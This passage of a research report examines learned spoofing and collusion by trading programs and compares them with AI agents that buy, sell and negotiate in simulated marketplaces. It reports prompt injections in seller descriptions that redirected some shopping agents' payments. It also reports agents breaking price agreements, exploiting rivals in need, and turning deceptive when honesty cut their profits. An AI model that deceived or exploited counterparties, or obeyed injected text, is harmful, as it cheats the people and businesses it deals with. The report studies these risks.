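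Neither model set off an alert while buying. As market makers, they set off alerts only by accidentally trading with themselves, when a new order matched one of their own waiting orders. Without controls, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions with no reminder and in 2 of 30 with a reminder. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions without controls.

The controls eliminated these alerts by blocking any order that would have traded with one of the model's own orders, so the lack of alerts was no evidence that the models had become more careful. The controls also lowered Sonnet's two-sided fills, the smaller of the quantities it bought and sold, by about 15%. Of the 89 orders the controls rejected, 63 broke a limit on the number of prices at which the model could quote, and 16 would have traded with the model's own orders. A control that blocked only self-trades might have removed the alerts while reducing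 fills much less.

The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without detectably reducing its trading. Haiku, which already rarely traded with itself, traded less after the reminder, but its alerts did not measurably fall.

Neither model set off an alert for spoofing, which is encouraging, but the test gave them little opportunity to discover the tactic. They made only 12 decisions per session, and nobody trained them on their profits. Byrd's program, by contrast, had ten simulated days to learn what was profitable. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a language model would behave if a firm had trained it to maximise trading profits.

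Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design a spoofing schedule that would avoid the alerts. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. They tried only one model and one wording, so another model or wording might have given a different result. Byrd's program learned to spoof without being asked, so refusals like these would not have prevented it. An automated search did find weaknesses in the alert rules.

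A detector trained on examples caught all the patterns the search had found, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a legitimate large market maker. Like Byrd's network, it was tested on the same kinds of strategy it had learned from, so it may not recognise unfamiliar ones as well.

Each language model traded alone against simulated background orders, so the experiments do not show what would happen if several such models responded to each other's orders.

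### What simulated markets leave open

None of these experiments shows that a program has taught itself to manipulate a real market. The profit from spoofing depends on how other traders react, which the designer of a simulation has to decide in advance. The traders that read the order book in Byrd's simulation kept using the same rule however much they lost, unlike those in Wang and Wellman's, which could stop relying on the book.

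The size of the reaction is also uncertain. Nandi and colleagues tested displayed orders in a second simulation, where more than 1,100 trading agents determined the price, with no formula linking it to the imbalance. Orders close to the best price moved the market, but making them six times as large barely increased the effect after one second. A simulation that assumes a proportional response would therefore exaggerate the profit from very large false orders.

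A learning program can discover spoofing only if the traders in its training market respond to its orders. If a firm trains the program on a recording of past trading, the other orders stay the same whatever the program does, so false orders bring no benefit. More realistic training has to include other traders' reactions, which also lets the program learn to manipulate those traders. A live market would provide real reactions, but García Arenas points out that training there is expensive because the program has to experiment often. Its experiments could also set off an exchange's alarms, a risk missing from Byrd's simulation, which had no exchange surveillance or fines.

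Manipulation may hurt people who never trade in the manipulated market. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, one trader in a simulated market also held outside contracts whose value depended on a benchmark, a published figure calculated from trades in that market. The study tested both simple manipulation and strategies produced by reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the traders' combined gains within the market but increased their total gains once the outside contracts were counted. Whoever held the other side of those contracts would lose money.

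### Learned collusion

Learning programs can also increase their profits by competing less with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that had private information about an asset's value and used reinforcement learning to trade. The speculators earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent. The reduced competition also made the market less efficient.

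Speculators can earn more when they both hold back. Suppose two speculators know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110. Each unit they buy raises the price by 0.1, and both pay the final price for all their units. If they compete, each buys about 33 units, the price rises to 106.7, and each earns 111. If each buys only 25, the price stops at 105 and each earns 125. The price then reflects only half of what they know, compared with two-thirds under competition.

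Each speculator could earn more by breaking this arrangement. If one bought 37.5 units while the other kept to 25, the first would earn about 141. Collusion can last only if something prevents this, such as the prospect of losing the other's cooperation, or if the programs never learn that they would earn more by deviating.

Unlike spoofers, colluding speculators send no false signals, so other traders cannot protect themselves by ignoring suspicious orders. The speculators trade less on what they know, which leaves less information in the price.

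The two kinds of learned behaviour can also occur together. García Arenas simulated two market-making programs with different attitudes to inventory, using the Amazon data and one-second steps. When each traded alone, starting with no shares, one manipulated about 25 times in 50 steps and the other about 15. When they traded in the same market after learning separately, they manipulated 27 and 30 times, because each could use the imbalances the other had created. Their large orders almost never cancelled each other out. But when both started with four shares to sell, they manipulated less in total than they had alone.

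### Intent when nobody chose the conduct

The US ban on spoofing depends on intent, which a program cannot legally form, so prosecutors have to look for intent in the people responsible for the program. The owner of a learning program may have set profit as its only goal and given no instructions like Coscia's, and the code may contain no rule that treats large orders differently from small ones.

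The owner's knowledge then becomes important. If tests showed that the program was spoofing and the owner used it anyway, prosecutors could argue that the owner had adopted its strategy. An owner who merely ignored warning signs might have been reckless, but recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing. Byrd notes that spoofing by a learning program may therefore not be a violation if its owner did not intend it. This gives firms a reason not to investigate their own programs too closely.

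One possible substitute for intent is a test of the program itself. García Arenas proposes comparing the program's expected future reward if its large order trades with its expected future reward if the order does not. If the expected reward is higher when the order does not trade, the sequence counts as spoofing. This test resembles the evidence that Coscia's software protected his large orders from trading, but it does not require anyone to have planned that protection.

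In García Arenas's model, a program that tolerates more inventory sometimes does better if its large order trades, because the order also makes it easier to resell the shares at a profit. The order misleads others just as much, but it is not spoofing under this test. García Arenas also argues that the wording of the American ban would not cover orders set to expire after a fraction of a second, even though this has the same effect as cancelling them.

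The European ban on misleading signals avoids some of these difficulties, because it could cover a large order that the program would have let execute. But a fund's genuine sell order can also make other traders expect a price fall that never comes, so regulators still need a way to distinguish such orders from manipulative ones. They would have to rely on patterns of behaviour, such as repeatedly trading on one side of the order book and withdrawing orders from the other.

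Another approach is to make firms responsible for testing and supervising what their programs learn. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require that firms use several detectors of unwanted behaviour during training. A regulator could punish a firm for skipping the tests that European rules already require, or for ignoring their results, without proving that anyone wanted to spoof.

This approach would probably be easier to enforce than one that requires working out what the program intended, since test records and supervisors' decisions are ordinary evidence. But a low score from a spoofing detector should not be enough to clear a program. A firm should also check whether other traders in the simulation lose much more when the program can place and cancel orders than when it cannot. In Byrd's simulated market, that comparison revealed large losses that the detector score alone would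 have missed.

Collusion is harder to fit into this framework. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and Dou and colleagues' speculators made none. A firm would also find nothing wrong if it tested its program alone, because the extra profit appears only when several programs trade in the same market. A regulator could test programs from different firms together, but the firms would probably object to sharing their code, as they did when the CFTC planned to inspect it.

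## How far the comparison with other AI agents holds

Outside financial markets, AI agents built on language models have begun to buy, sell and negotiate for people, and several researchers see trading programs as a preview of how these agents will treat each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the Flash Crash as their main example of a feedback loop between automated systems. Competition pushes owners toward agents that act faster than people can supervise, so people react too late to failures. Hammond and colleagues expect the danger to grow if a few AI models run a vast number of seemingly different agents, because those agents may all respond to a signal in the same way.

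*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls high-speed trading a "cautionary tale" and predicts "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain with each other far more often than people could. Owners of better assistants would get better deals each time, and some agents might learn to exploit specific weaknesses in others. The damage would spread further if the agents' markets were more closely connected to the human economy. The paper suggests that a separate currency for agents could partly insulate the human economy.

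*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) acknowledges that trading algorithms are "far simpler" than the AI agents it discusses. It treats this as a further reason for concern, since AI agents would have "even more flexible means" of exploiting a situation like the Flash Crash. But flexibility can also protect an agent, because it may notice a trick that a fixed formula cannot.

The Flash Crash is a better precedent for instability than for exploitation, because exploitation played only a small part in it. Timber Hill's robot and the trapped Ethereum bots are closer to the exploitation of weaknesses that Tomašev and colleagues fear.

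Outright critics of the comparison are hard to find. The blogger meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, accepts it but argues that the lesson of finance is to have operational controls in place before a failure, and that AI does not need a literal circuit breaker. Experiments raise more serious doubts. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random in simulated markets. All the models in each market were the same, yet the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as their share grew, so similar behaviour does not have to destabilise a market.

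The comparison sometimes holds. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that ran the same model and sold the same product for 365 days. With Gemini 3 Flash, the firms undercut each other until 87% of them went bankrupt. The figure was 67% with GPT 5.4 and zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each result comes from only three runs, but the differences suggest that the choice of model matters at least as much as the firms sharing one.

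### Experiments with shopping and bargaining agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft Research. AI assistants shopped on behalf of customers, and other agents sold on behalf of restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The assistants searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid. Each assistant was supposed to find the cheapest deal that met all its customer's requirements.

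The researchers tested manipulation by putting misleading text in some businesses' descriptions. They tried fake awards, invented customer numbers, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the strongest injections had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected every payment to the manipulator. Newer models may do better against these texts, but the researchers wrote them in advance and did not adapt them to each model's defences, as a real attacker could.

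Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases and rarely choosing the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 shopped for contractors, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could therefore gain more by answering faster than by offering a better price, as in the race for stale quotes.

A similar remedy might work if the marketplace held proposals for a minute and delivered them together, as a batch auction does with orders. The experiment gives some reason for optimism, because the leading models chose almost evenly among identical businesses regardless of their position in a list of search results. The models seem to have trouble waiting for alternatives rather than comparing them. Bansal and colleagues did not test this remedy. Their agents did not learn from earlier rounds, so no seller had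 the chance to discover the bias and exploit it.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100, and nobody could intervene once bargaining started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count, and in two of them it randomly gave about half the employees a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5.

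For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (the median price was $12). One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. People with the weaker model clearly did worse, but this is not necessarily exploitation in the sense used for trading programs. Opus may have opened with better prices and held out longer, without predicting anything about Haiku.

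A clearer case of exploitation comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which AI agents run competing vending machines. In July 2026, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for no less than $2.15. When they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If three machines each sold 100 bottles at $2.15, each would make a profit of $65. If all their customers then went to the cheapest machine, Sol would sell 300 bottles and make $192.

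Sol used a promise to get its rivals to raise their prices and then profited from the result, much as a spoofer does with a false order. Vending Times (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the test, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus with $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200, so the agent that broke the most agreements did not make the most money.

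Some agents also exploited rivals in need. Futurism describes an earlier test in which Claude sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a later Claude model planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The plan resembles the JELLY trade, in which the trader created the forced position. But the simulation scores agents on their final bank balance, so it is weak evidence of how an assistant would behave if its owner asked only for a fair deal on a bicycle.

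Other results suggest that agents often fail to use what they know about each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of what the other cared about. That side's written reasoning showed it understood the list, but it did not reliably get a better deal. When only the seller had the list, it tended to give the buyer what the buyer wanted, so the seller did worse and the buyer did better than with no information.

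This is the best evidence against applying the lessons of trading directly to other AI agents. In trading, a firm that can predict a rival's next order usually knows how to profit from it. The evidence comes from two open models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and Sol's conduct suggests that some newer models are less accommodating. An opponent could exploit these agents more easily by opening with an extreme offer, because in the same experiment the final price depended much more on the first price named than on what the deal was worth to each side.

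### Repeatable reactions and shared weaknesses

Timber Hill's robot changed its price by a fixed rule after every trade. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so a single test reveals less about it. This makes one agent harder to exploit than a simple trading program, but an opponent can still profit from a preference that decides 60% or more of purchases.

Testing other AI agents is also cheaper. The futures traders Clark-Joseph studied each lost thousands of dollars a day on their small test orders. A failed attempt to mislead a shopping agent may cost only as much as sending a message.

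A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others. If it costs $200 to find and earns $2 from each victim, it loses money against 50 agents but makes $1,800 against 1,000. The experiments support part of this argument, since weaknesses in *Magentic Marketplace* were consistent within a model and differed widely between models. The experiments did not measure how far a trick spreads among agents that people use, so the conclusion that shared models make exploitation easier rests mostly on reasoning. A developer can also correct every copy at once if someone reports the problem.

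### How soon the losses show

A trading firm can add up its gains and losses every evening. Timber Hill still missed small losses for months, but GSA Capital noticed Coscia's orders because of its own losses. Someone who uses an AI agent to buy one used bicycle has no such record and cannot see what a better agent would have paid.

*Project Deal* provides direct evidence of this problem. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the purchases and sales made by Haiku, the weaker model. Exploitation can therefore continue unnoticed more easily than in trading, though the evidence comes from one pilot study with volunteers from a single company.

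Anthropic could measure the losses because the same items sold in several parallel markets. A company with millions of users could compare similar purchases in much the same way, but a single user could not. Lies about quality are easier to discover than bad prices. For example, in the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), buyers learn an item's true quality once they have paid for it.

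### Pauses and spending limits

The Chicago exchange could stop E-mini trading for five seconds because every order passed through its computers. A single online marketplace could do the same, but agents that bargain by e-mail or across many websites have no common operator. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when agents' behaviour crosses certain thresholds, but someone would first have to be able to see and stop all the interactions.

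Without a pause, a chain reaction is harder to stop than in trading, but most exploitation is little affected. Coscia's trades, for example, were too quick and moved prices too little to trigger a circuit breaker. These conclusions are inferences, because none of the marketplace experiments tested a pause.

Limits on each agent are more useful and do not need a central operator. The $100 budget in *Project Deal* capped what any employee could lose, whereas Knight Capital's position limit could not stop its orders. Such controls have to work even if the model misbehaves. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed academic designs for trading with language models and found none that described order limits or a kill switch outside the model. The Bank of England is studying kill switches for AI trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial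 Risks* (2026).

### Identity and common rules

Traders on an exchange may be anonymous to each other, but the exchange knows which firm sent each order and can punish that firm. AI agents are easy to create and discard, so Hammond and colleagues propose giving them unique identifiers, which would let them build reputations.

Karten and colleagues tested what happens when one dishonest agent controls several seller identities. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and the dishonest agent advertised poor cars as good ones. Whenever an identity's reputation fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent replaced that identity with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8. The agent received less than 5% of revenue when it controlled three of the twelve sellers, and 10 to 17% when it controlled nine.

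Three-quarters of the sellers together took at most about a sixth of the revenue, so most buyers' agents were far from helpless. Still, honest sellers had near-perfect reputations, and the buyers did not consistently use reputation to tell them from the others. The experiment suggests that easily created identities make exploitation easier than it is on an exchange. It cannot show how much permanent identities would help, because it did not include a market that had them.

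A bad reputation also has to carry consequences. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews studies in which agents became deceptive once honesty reduced their profits, and proposes that marketplaces impose penalties through reputation scores. Laws against fraud still apply to the people who use agents, but Anthropic notes that no legal framework exists specifically for AI models that make deals for someone. The nearest precedent may come from Ethereum, where the lack of agreed rules helped the Peraire-Bueno brothers win an acquittal in November 2026, a year after their trial ended in a hung jury.

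Identification can also help an exploiter, as it helped Veiby and Larsen recognise Timber Hill's robot. A marketplace could reduce this risk by verifying who owns an agent without revealing which model it runs.

### When both sides can gain

When a sniper takes a stale quote, the sniper's gain is the market maker's loss, but in most bargaining both sides can gain. Suppose the owner of a bicycle would accept $30 and a buyer would pay up to $80. A sale at any price in between gives them a combined gain of $50. If the buyer's agent rejects a price of $65 as possible exploitation, the buyer misses a gain of $15 and the seller misses one of $35.

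Guarding against exploitation can therefore be expensive. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, found that most models got more out of a deal as sellers than as buyers, partly because they walked away more often when selling. When an acceptable deal was possible, the model GLM 5.1 always reached one as a buyer but only 90.2% of the time as a seller. It would have to earn about 11% more on each completed sale to make up for the lost ones. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a deal 99.8% of the time as a buyer and 96.5% as a seller.

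In the used-car market, bids fell from about ten to six per round as the dishonest agent's share of sellers rose from a quarter to three-quarters. Some of this drop was sensible, because fewer honestly described cars were for sale. Karten and colleagues told some buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality and the seller's reputation. With half the sellers dishonest, this cut the dishonest agent's share of revenue by about 30% and left the volume of trading roughly unchanged. Checking specific claims therefore reduced trade much less than a general reluctance to buy did.

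Knowing what the other side wants can help both parties. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues studied, the combined benefit to buyer and seller rose by about 5% when each knew the other's priorities. Trading programs have little use for such knowledge except to get a better price.

Mild exploitation is easier when both sides can gain than it is in trading, because the victim may still be better off accepting the deal. The possibility of mutual gain also limits how much an exploiter can take, since a buyer who can walk away is in a much stronger position than a fund facing a margin call. The experiments show that refusing deals means giving up possible gains, and we can infer from this that sensible owners would tolerate some exploitation, but the experiments don't show that directly. Better models may reduce the need to choose between tolerating exploitation and giving up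 gains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable agents achieved more of the possible joint gain and were better at avoiding contracts that would leave them worse off.
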